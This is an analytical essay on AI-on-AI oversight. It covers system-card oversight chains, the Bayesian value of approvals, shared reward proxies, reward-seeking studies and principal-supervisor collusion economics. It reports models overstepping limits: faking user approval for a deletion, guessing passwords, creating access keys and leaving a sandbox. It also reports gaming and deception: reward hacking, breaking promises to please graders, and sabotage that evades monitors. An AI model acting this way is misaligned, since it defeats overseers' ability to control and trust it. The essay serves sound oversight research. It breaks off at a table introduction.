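# Does oversight still work when the overseer and the overseen share the same objective?

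## How AI oversees AI, and what makes a check independent

AI developers use AI systems to grade, monitor and audit other AI systems. While one model is in training, another scores its answers. Before release, other models test it in simulated situations and look for bad behaviour. After release, others read the logs of what it did. Developers use AI for this work mainly because an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps and runs software as it goes) produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and a large company runs many agents at once.

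Oversight involves three parties. The principal is the developer, user or public that oversight serves. The overseen is the model, person or body whose work is under review, and the overseer does the reviewing. Economists studied this arrangement in firms and government agencies long before language models existed, and they call the overseen the "agent" and the overseer the "supervisor". When one overseer reports to another, they form an oversight chain, usually with people at or near the top.

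An AI overseer is often similar to the system it oversees. One company may have built both from similar data and trained them toward similar targets. An editor who learned spelling from the same faulty dictionary as the author would miss the mistakes it taught them both, so a manuscript with no corrections would be weak evidence that the spelling was right. Whether AI oversight of AI has the same problem depends on what the two systems share.

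### A chain from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 documents one such chain in detail. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.) Nearly every automated overseer named in the card is itself a Claude model.

The chain begins in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. A grader assigns the score. Some graders are fixed rules, such as tests that a program must pass. Others are judge models, which are language models that grade or approve another model's output. Many developers also use a reward model, trained to predict which outputs people would prefer or which best fit a written set of principles. All of these produce a proxy score, a measurable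 target that stands in for what the principal wants.

A second layer of oversight covers the training itself. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, read samples of Mythos 5.1's training episodes at every step. It looked for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and judged whether each attempt had earned reward.

In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 that followed, an investigator model played the user in about 4,100 sessions, inventing tools and their results and rewinding the conversation to try different approaches. The scenarios came from a list of about 2,100, most of them written by hand. The investigators were Claude Mythos 5, the direct predecessor, and a variant of it trained only to be helpful. Mythos 5 also judged each session on several dozen dimensions, and by its own scores it misbehaves more than Mythos 5.1, the model it was judging.

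Another automated pipeline reviewed logs of the new model's work inside the company. It flagged cases, under 0.01% of the outputs it covered, in which the model got around a restriction. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

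Near the end, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a late draft of the card's alignment section and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 judged it "accurate and unusually candid", with some reservations about which incidents it left out or covered only in aggregate. Anthropic calls this review experimental.

People read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts that the evaluations generated. For at least one analysis, models had already selected what people would review. Automated monitoring flagged transcripts, a Claude-based investigator examined the model's internal activity in them, Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed the groups. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, and describes an audit with the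 same basic design, again relying on an investigator and a judge.

The people at the top of the chain may not provide an independent check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives several reasons. People who must approve one agent action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The record of a single run mixes reasoning, tool calls and messages between components, often more than a reviewer can follow. And people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view tend to agree with it. A person who reads a pre-sorted sample with the judge's scores attached is therefore partly repeating the judge's assessment.

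### What an approval is worth

An overseer's verdict is useful to the principal if it changes what the principal has reason to believe. Suppose that 10% of the outputs a model submits are bad. The overseer approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are good and 855 of those pass; 100 are bad and 20 of those pass. The chance that an approved output is bad is therefore

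20 / (855 + 20) ≈ 2.3%.

Approval cuts the principal's risk of accepting a bad output from 10% to 2.3%. Rejection is informative too, since 80 of the 125 rejected outputs (64%) are bad.

Now suppose the overseer approves 95% of the 900 good outputs and 95% of the 100 bad ones. It passes 855 good outputs and 95 bad ones, so 10% of the approved outputs are bad, the same share the principal started with. Strictness alone would not help, because an overseer that rejected half of all outputs at random would still leave the share at 10%. The overseer lowers that share only if it approves good outputs at a higher rate than bad ones.

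The starting figure of 10% describes outputs that the overseen has already selected. A model may draft ten answers, rank them with a reward model and submit the winner. If the overseer then runs the same reward model on the winner, the score will be high because the model chose that answer for its score. From here on, an independent check means a verdict that gives the principal information about true quality beyond what the overseen's own selection already settled. Independence is a matter of degree. An overseer from the same family as the overseen can still provide an independent check, and may well do so in the first example.

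Independence in this sense also depends on the pair, since a verifier may be independent of one builder and correlated with another. Ghanem (2026) makes this point in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software. He proposes a measure called the coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often faults escape a pair with how often they would escape if the two parties' errors were unrelated.

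The principal cannot tell a useful overseer from a useless one by their verdicts alone. The useful overseer above approves 87.5% of what it sees and the useless one 95%, and those figures don't show which is which. To tell them apart, somebody has to test the overseer on work whose quality is already known. Anthropic did a version of this with Opus 4.8 as the monitor. It instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task together without raising suspicion. Across 24 such tasks, Mythos 5.1 finished the harmful part unnoticed 16–17% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and about 25% of the time when the monitor could not. The denominator includes runs in which Mythos 5.1 failed at the sabotage, so the share of completed sabotage that went unnoticed must be at least as high. The principal also needs to know how often the monitor lets good work through,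 which these rates don't measure.

Such tests also leave out the many faults that neither party would recognise as faults. The attacker deliberately did something forbidden, and the monitor was looking for exactly that.

### Slips and target errors

A slip is a bad output that also scores badly on the proxy, such as a program that crashes or fails its tests, or an answer that contradicts itself. A target error is a bad output that scores well on the proxy. An overseer that relies on the same proxy will catch slips but approve target errors.

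The two overseers in the worked example could therefore be the same model. If all the bad outputs are slips, it approves 20% of them and the principal's risk falls to 2.3%, but if they are all target errors, it approves 95% of them and the risk stays at 10%. If the bad outputs are half slips and half target errors, about 6.3% of approved outputs are bad, and more than four fifths of those are target errors. A developer who tests the overseer only on slips will greatly overestimate how well it works.

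Mythos 5.1's training produced a clear case of target error. In some practice tasks, the model had to operate a computer through the screen, starting from a login page with no password provided. The proxy score favoured runs that got past the page anyway, so the model learned to guess common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123" and, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys for itself. Anthropic found the problem through manual review, fairly early in the run. According to the company, automated checks struggled because a model-based classifier often can't tell what counts as cheating in settings this complex. Checks before training had also missed the problem, partly because Anthropic had run them with older, weaker models that could not find some of the exploits. A later audit of every such environment found that around half either rewarded this kind of cheating or left an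 opening for it.

The figures for coding tasks look better. On a shared set of tasks, Opus 4.8 flagged attempted cheating in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model compared, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. On a large family of coding tasks, it judged that Mythos 5.1's cheating earned reward in only about 0.06% of episodes. Attempts that earn no reward are no great threat to training, since training doesn't reinforce them. But the 0.06% includes only the target errors that Opus 4.8 detected. It would leave out any cheating that looked like honest work to Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher by an unknown amount.

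### Three things that sharing an objective can mean

People who say that two systems "share an objective" may mean any of three situations. These have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

In the plainest case, both parties want the same outcome. This is no problem when the outcome is good work. It becomes a problem when both gain from the output being approved, whatever its quality, because the overseer can then see a fault and keep quiet. The standard example is a human auditor who hopes to be reappointed by the client. For language models, the evidence of such partiality in this chain is slight. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it in some cases that Claude had written them and in others that another company's model had. It was more lenient towards Claude by only about 0.1 points out of 10, though it is the first model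 since Claude Opus 4.7 to show the bias clearly.

Two models can also have learned from the same proxy score. If a developer trains a model against a reward model and trains the judge on the same preference data, both will favour whatever the data wrongly favour. The judge will then miss those errors in the model's work, even if it reports its assessment honestly and neither model has a stake in the other's success. As a precaution against a similar problem, Anthropic's alignment tests do not reuse the tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training, except where marked in the card.

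Sharing a lineage is not strictly the same as sharing an objective, though it is often called that. A model's lineage is its base model, training data, training procedure and developer. Two models of one lineage may have different or even opposed instructions and still make the same mistakes, because they share a sense of what normal work looks like. According to Ghanem, a family of models tends not to flag the software flaws it tends to write, because it judges them unlikely to be wrong. The login pages fit this pattern. When Anthropic built a separate test for password guessing, Mythos 5.1 and every other released Claude model it tested tried to guess in 100% of runs. Claude models are unlikely to catch a habit so common among them. This isn't proof, since a model may object to another model doing what it does itself, but it shows why their ability to catch the habit needs testing.

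### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers had terms for independent checking before AI developers needed them. The current edition of Standard 1012 (IEEE, 2025), from the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, covers verification (whether a product meets its requirements) and validation (whether it serves its intended use). For critical systems, an outside organisation may do this work, and under the standard it should be independent in three ways. Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem, using their own tools where possible. Managerial independence means they decide what to examine and can report their findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. According to a National Academies Press volume,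 independence is the most misunderstood feature of such reviews, and deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut the reviews back.

When the standard was written, it was reasonable to assume that reviewers from a separate organisation would think at least partly independently. Ghanem argues that this assumption fails with AI, because two firms with different owners, managers and budgets may license the same model or adapt their models from the same base. The firms are then managerially and financially independent but have the same blind spots. Buying from a different vendor helps less than one might expect, because vendors train on overlapping public data. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 programs from nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. He notes that nobody has yet measured correlated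 failure across all three roles of building, defending and attacking, so his larger claim remains a hypothesis.

Relying on the developer's evidence can also reduce a reviewer's technical independence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. It based its assessment primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Over ten business days, METR added a small number of its own tests, which were its main way of detecting whether the supplied scores were misleading. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it, which could weaken METR's managerial independence.

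Outside testers with their own evidence have found problems that the internal chain missed. In one of thousands of trials run by an Anthropic partner, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, but acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed both this case and the more serious break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, which external evaluators caught.

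## When both models are trained toward the same score

An internal chain of overseers can miss a fault even when every overseer works as its developer intended. An overseer that judges by the same score the overseen model was trained on catches only that model's mistakes in pursuing the score, and further training tends to remove those mistakes.

Let U be the true value of an output to the principal, and V its proxy score. The overseen model looks for outputs with a high V. The overseer also estimates V, perhaps with some random error, and approves the output if the estimate is high enough. For a given V, the error is independent of U, so the overseer is no more likely to err when the work is bad than when it is good.

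Take two outputs with the same V, one good and one bad. The overseer has the same chance of approving either, so

P(approve | U, V) = P(approve | V).

Bayes' rule then gives

P(U | V, approve) = P(U | V) × P(approve | U, V) / P(approve | V) = P(U | V).

Anyone who already knows the score therefore learns nothing about true value from the overseer's verdict. Principals usually don't know the score, so they can learn from an approval that it was probably high. This helps while the overseen model submits both high-scoring and low-scoring work. Once it submits only high-scoring work, principals can predict the verdict and so learn nothing from it.

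Suppose a model submits 100 outputs, of which 70 are good, 20 are slips and 10 are target errors. For simplicity, assume the overseer judges the score perfectly. It rejects the 20 slips and approves the other 80, of which 10 are bad. The share of bad outputs falls from 30% before the check to 12.5% after it, so the principal benefits considerably even though the overseer catches no target errors.

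The developer then trains the model further on the same score. The slips disappear because the score penalises them. In the worst case, the model replaces every slip with a bad output that scores well, so it submits 70 good outputs and 30 target errors. The overseer approves all 100, and 30% of the approved outputs are bad, the same share as there would be without an overseer.

Training usually also improves some of the work. The last row of the table shows the result if half of the slips become good outputs and half become target errors.

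| Stage | Good | Slips | Target errors | Rejected | Bad share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 12.5% |
| After, worst case | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| After, half the slips become good work | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

Even in the last row, approved work is worse than it was before the further training. To avoid that, training would have to turn at least 17.5 of every 20 slips into good work. The principal gets 80 good outputs in that row instead of 70, so the training may still have been worthwhile, but the overseer no longer contributes anything. In both cases, a developer who watches only the rejection rate will see it fall from 20% to zero, just as it would if the model had stopped making mistakes.

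### How two models come to share a score

The simplest way to give the overseer and the overseen the same objective is to use one reward model for both training and oversight. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as many rounds of training in which a reward model or a judge model scores new outputs and the developer trains on the results. If that scoring model also decides whether the finished model is fit for release, it is evaluating a model that has been trained over many rounds to score well with it. Training a second reward model on the same preference data only partly solves this, since both will tend to learn the mistakes in the data.

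A developer may instead write a set of principles, often called a constitution, and use it both to train the model and to instruct the judge. Suppose the principles require answers to cite sources but don't require the sources to support the claims. The model learns to add citations, and the judge gives credit for them whether or not they support the claims. Two models can interpret the same sentence differently, so a shared text probably produces less overlap between the model and the judge than a shared reward model does. People can also read the text and notice what it leaves out, which is much harder to do with a reward model's internal numbers.

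Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, can have the same effect. A developer who wants a cheap monitor might distil it from the model it will watch, and the monitor would then inherit that model's standard for good work. The monitored model can also be distilled from its monitor. According to Lambert, several developers now train a group of specialist models and distil them into a single final model. If one of the specialists later graded the final model, it would be grading imitations of its own answers.

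Sometimes an overseer is rewarded when the model it oversees succeeds. For example, a developer might train a coding model and a reviewing model as a team and reward both whenever the finished program passes its tests. The reviewer gains by stopping programs that would fail the tests, so it learns to catch the mistakes in them. But it loses the reward if it stops a faulty program that would have passed, so it may approve the program even when it recognises the fault.

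An overseer can also start with its own standard and lose it. If the developer uses the overseer's verdicts as a reward, those verdicts become part of V, and the overseen model learns to produce whatever the overseer approves, including bad work that the overseer fails to recognise as bad. Something similar happens more slowly if the developer never trains on the verdicts but keeps choosing the version of the model that the overseer rates highest.

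### How far a proxy can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a developer optimises a model harder against an imperfect score. Human judgments of every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised language models against the proxies, using reinforcement learning in some runs and best-of-n sampling in others, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

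With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score was close to

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then matched the results of a test with n up to 60,000. A similar formula, with β log d in place of βd, fitted the results for reinforcement learning.

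The experiments had no separate overseer. If one had used the proxy as its standard, then past the peak it would have rated each version of the model above the one before, even though the later version was worse. Making the overseer stricter wouldn't have helped, because it would have required higher proxy scores, and training toward those was already making the model worse.

Some of the gap between proxy and gold is statistical. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then, on average, half of any high score is noise, so an output that scores 2 has an expected true quality of 1. If the overseer runs the same reward model again, it gets 2 again and the estimate stays at 1. A second score with its own independent noise would add information. It would average 1 for outputs like this, and if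 it came out at 0, the principal should lower the estimate to about 0.67.

In this simple case, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly than the score does. But in the experiments, the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was not this simple or something other than noise was involved.

In these experiments, larger proxies and more preference data both improved gold scores, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Many developers add a training penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Here, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point.

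These models were small by present standards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. According to their review of work since 2022, the same rise and fall appears when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and combining several reward models or scoring pessimistically can weaken the effect.

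Their own question was how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true quality can be no larger than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point a larger K buys nothing, because the data have run out. The data also run out slowly: in the experiments, true quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, and this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

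If p is 1, the ceiling is about 5.2σ with 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it by 16%, to about 6.0σ.

The ceiling applies to any way of choosing an answer from those comparisons. That includes having one model write answers and a second filter them, if the second has learned only from the same comparisons. Real overseers have also learned from earlier training on general text, which this analysis leaves out. A second model may well help in practice, but any help it gives comes from something other than the shared comparisons.

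Developers now apply far more optimisation than Gao and colleagues did. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning takes more computing power than pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Beam, a recent model, went through more than 100 million practice attempts in four weeks.

### Models that aim at the grader

In the cases so far, the developer set up the shared score, knowingly or not. A model may also learn on its own to work out what its grader scores highly and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They use "grader" to mean a reward model in training, a judge in a test, or a monitor after release, so the term covers most of the automated overseers in a chain.

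In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a reinforcement-learning run, returned 4. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The tendency is hard to measure because a model that serves its user and a model that serves its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, since a capable model may infer that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which graders prefer one coding style and some other party prefers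 the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Comparing the code the two copies wrote showed whose preference the model followed.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The other party was either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. Early trials with documents about only one party had failed, because a model that learned one party's preference tended to generalize it to the others.

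They first tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did less well with the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader. They attributed this to that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's leaning toward graders.

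They then applied the method to four saved stages of the o3 run, all without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones, no matter which party was on the other side. The model's preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

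For the promise task, they also replaced the coding styles with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish the job. When the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, the late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early-stage model's rates were 40% and 24%. Both were lower than its rate before training on the documents, so the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. That effect applies to both copies and doesn't explain the gap between them. A second task, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

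A principal who tested the late stage with a grader known to reward honesty would find that the model nearly always keeps its word. The 9% would be accurate for that test, but it would predict very poorly what the model does when it believes that only finished work counts.

Reward-seeking also seems to go with cheating. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. After this training, the average shift toward the grader's preference on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that the difference between the two models fits Redwood's impression of how much each had learned to cheat.

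The chain that Anthropic built for Mythos 5.1 shows hints of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic looked at internal activity during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that later monitored Mythos 5.1's training. Anthropic found signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. This is weaker evidence than the o3 results, because a model can be aware of a grader without serving it.

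The o3 results come from one training run, and the effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or something particular to OpenAI's run may have caused it.

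### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In theory, the variety of training tasks should matter. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 practice attempts. If they cover 10 kinds of task, the model gets 100 attempts at each, perhaps enough to learn a separate habit for every kind. If they cover 100 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each. Either way, a general strategy such as "work out what the grader checks, and do that" gets practice in all 1,000. More variety should therefore favor general strategies over separate habits. Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, but it scores lower where the grader rewards something else.

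*Physics of RL* works this idea out in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more variety is needed for it to win, but in the model it always wins with enough variety. The boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since proposed a more general theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Lambert puts the number of environments in current training at around a million, so the prediction is relevant to how developers train models now.

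If it is right, developers face an awkward choice. They usually correct a target error by adding training tasks in which a model that pursues the proxy instead of the real goal scores badly. This works on a narrow habit, such as guessing passwords on login pages. But a reward-seeker works out what the new tasks reward and scores well on those too, so the training has nothing to penalise. The extra tasks also make training more varied.

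A trait can spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the chance of reward depends only on an output's hidden quality, and the experimenters make an irrelevant trait more common among the better outputs. The results link the direction in which training moves a trait to the trait's initial correlation with reward. Two models trained on the same score may therefore come to share habits that don't affect the score, and neither would have learned from it that those habits are a problem.

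### If the shared score is the right one

One could argue that a shared objective is harmless if it is a good one. If V always matched U, no bad output would score well, so there would be no target errors. Two models trained toward such a score would agree because both were right.

The principal wanted a check partly to find out whether the score is good, and agreement between the two models can't show that. Suppose the principal is 80% confident in the score. If the score is sound, two models trained on it might agree on 95% of outputs. If it is flawed, they would agree just as often, because they share the flaw. Seeing them agree therefore leaves the principal's confidence at 80%.

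A score that is right most of the time can also fail. Optimising against the proxies that Gao and colleagues trained improved the answers at first, but later failed because it took the model toward answers on which the proxies were wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others, which shows that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is safe under any amount of optimisation only if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true objective does.

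The reply does work where somebody has established by other means that the score is right. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can share a standard with the program that checks them, because mathematicians have separately satisfied themselves that whatever the checker accepts follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. No comparable guarantee exists for most of what language models do, such as giving advice or running a company's software.

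Developers can still check whether a score is a good guide to a model's behaviour, but they need evidence other than the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would raise a small model's results on public safety benchmarks. The benchmarks covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also helped on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in separate conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, and on larger models. Here, optimising for the score also improved the behaviour it was meant to measure. Rerunning the original benchmarks could not have shown this, because the results would have been high either way.

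### What agreement is still good for

An overseer trained toward the same score is still useful for catching slips, which are common when a model is new or has little time for a task. It can also save people time. In the worked example, a person who reads only the 80 approved outputs will find a target error in one of every eight, compared with one in ten among all 100. This saving disappears as the model stops making slips, so a developer has to keep measuring it.

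Asking the same judge several times also helps somewhat, because judge models often give different verdicts on the same output and averaging removes much of that random variation. Averaging doesn't remove errors that every run repeats, so five approvals from one judge may amount to little more than a single careful approval.

The principal can learn more when the two models disagree than when they agree. If the overseer rejects an output despite being trained toward the same score as the overseen model, either the output is a one-off error or one of the models has learned the score incorrectly. If the overseer approves nearly everything for months and then begins to reject outputs, the overseen model, the tasks or the overseer has changed, and a person should find out which.

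## Designing contracts that stop a supervisor from covering for an agent

An overseer can have a sound standard, recognise a fault and still approve the work because they gain more by not reporting it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s in models with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. They ask how much the principal must pay the supervisor to report truthfully, and whether truthful reports are worth that payment.

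In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) gives the example of a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner of the workshop can't base the worker's pay on the true number of faults, so an engineer inspects a sample and reports what it contains. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, a flat wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer earns the same whatever the report. The owner can then tie the worker's pay to the report.

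Hidden payments change this because every fault the engineer leaves out raises the worker's pay, and the two can share the extra money. They do best by reporting no faults, whatever the sample contained, so the owner learns nothing and has no reason to hire an engineer. Such a payment is a side transfer, which can be anything of value that the agent gives the supervisor without the principal seeing it. Tirole expected most side transfers to be something other than money. As evidence that coalitions between supervisors and agents exist, he cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and told management little.

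### Four states of the world

In the version he published in 1986, Tirole gave the supervisor information that is harder to abuse. The agent's output x is productivity plus effort:

x = θ + e.

The agent's productivity θ is either low or high. The agent knows which before choosing how hard to work, but the principal sees only the output and can't tell a productive agent who makes little effort from an unproductive one who works hard. The supervisor either finds proof of the agent's productivity or finds nothing, so there are four possible states of the world.

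| Productivity | What the supervisor finds | What the supervisor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Proof | "Low" or nothing |
| Low | Nothing | Nothing |
| High | Nothing | Nothing |
| High | Proof | "High" or nothing |

The proof is hard information, meaning that the principal can verify it. The supervisor can hide it but can't forge it. The agent knows whether the supervisor has found any proof, and the two can make a secret deal before the supervisor reports. Tirole assumes that they keep the deal.

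Suppose productivity is 100 or 120 and effort e costs the agent e²/200. Another unit of effort costs e/100, so more effort is worth its cost until e reaches 100, where the total cost is 50. An unproductive agent working that hard produces 200. A productive agent can produce 200 with an effort of 80, which costs 32, or 18 less.

To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that pay must cover the agent's effort in every state. If the principal pays 50 for an output of 200, it has to pay 68 for an output of 220, since otherwise the productive agent will ease off and produce only 200. With proof of high productivity, the principal could insist on 220 and pay only 50. The proof therefore saves the principal 18, which is also what the agent gains if the proof stays hidden.

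If the supervisor and agent can't collude, a flat wage works here as it did in the workshop, because the supervisor has no reason to withhold the proof. But if side transfers are possible, the agent can offer the supervisor 9 of the 18 to report nothing, and the supervisor accepts because the wage is the same either way.

### The coalition constraint

Let S be the supervisor's pay, W the agent's pay and g(e) the cost of the agent's effort. Write "1" for what happens if the supervisor reveals proof of high productivity and "0" for what happens if the supervisor hides it. The pair will reveal the proof only if

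S₁ + W₁ − g(e₁) ≥ S₀ + W₀ − g(e₀).

The supervisor and agent's combined pay, net of effort, must be at least as high when they reveal the proof as when they hide it. In the example, revealing it cuts the agent's net pay from 18 to 0, so the supervisor's pay must rise by at least 18.

Proof of low productivity causes no such trouble. It excuses a low output, so the agent is glad for the principal to see it.

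A contract is collusion-proof if the supervisor and agent gain nothing by jointly misreporting. The principal loses nothing by considering only such contracts, a result Tirole calls the equivalence principle. Suppose the supervisor's flat wage is 20 and the pair collude as above. The principal pays the supervisor 20 and the agent 68, and the agent then passes 9 to the supervisor, so the supervisor ends up with 29 and the agent with 59. The principal could instead have promised them these amounts directly, in return for the proof and an output of 220. The total would still have been 88, and the pair would have gained nothing by colluding.

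The principle has exceptions. If the agent can reward the supervisor more cheaply than the principal can, the principal may prefer to let the agent do it. And if most supervisors are honest but the principal can't tell which ones, paying all of them not to collude may cost more than letting the dishonest few collude.

How much collusion costs the principal depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. A reward for proof makes the supervisor's income depend on whether proof turns up, but a risk-neutral supervisor cares only about average income. If proof of high productivity turns up a quarter of the time, the principal can offer a bonus of 18 and cut the base wage by 4.5. The principal then gets the proof while the supervisor's average pay stays the same, so the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing.

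At the other extreme, an infinitely risk-averse supervisor judges a contract by its worst outcome. Such a supervisor won't accept a lower base wage in exchange for a bonus, so the principal pays the full bonus on top of that wage. The principal does better to leave the money with the agent, who in Tirole's model signs before learning the state and will accept lower pay in other states in exchange. The principal then makes no use of proof of high productivity, but still benefits from proof of low productivity, which the supervisor supplies without a bonus.

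Between these extremes, the principal pays the supervisor most for proof of high productivity. The principal also gives the agent more net pay when the supervisor proves high productivity than when the supervisor proves low productivity. If the two couldn't collude, the agent's net pay would be the same in both cases. The extra pay means the agent loses less from exposure, and so has less to offer the supervisor for staying silent.

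Tirole describes the supervisor as an advocate for the agent. The supervisor readily gives the principal evidence that excuses the agent, but needs an incentive to report evidence against the agent.

### Side transfers that lose value on the way

In Tirole's model, the supervisor receives everything the agent gives up. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) drops this assumption. In this paper, the agent is a regulated firm, the supervisor is a regulatory agency and the principal is Congress. The paper builds on George Stigler's argument that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

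Firms sometimes bribe officials, but they can also hold out the prospect of a job, befriend the staff, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help politicians who have influence over it. Much of the value of such favours is lost. Laffont and Tirole assume that a favour worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ, where λ covers such things as the legal risk and the official's preference for cash. If hiding the proof is worth B to the firm, the most it can deliver to the agency is B/(1 + λ), so Congress must offer the agency that much for disclosing the proof. With λ = 1, the reward is B/2, half of what it would be if no value were lost.

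Congress can also reduce B, the value of hiding the proof. In the numerical example, B was 18 because the principal demanded an effort of 100 from an unproductive agent, and a productive agent could produce the same result with less effort. If the principal lowers that demand when it has no proof, B falls to 14 at an effort of 80 and to 10 at an effort of 60, but the principal loses some output.

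The next table gives the principal's best choices if the four states are equally likely and the supervisor must receive at least a base wage in each. Profit is output minus the agent's pay and the supervisor's reward, without subtracting the base wage.

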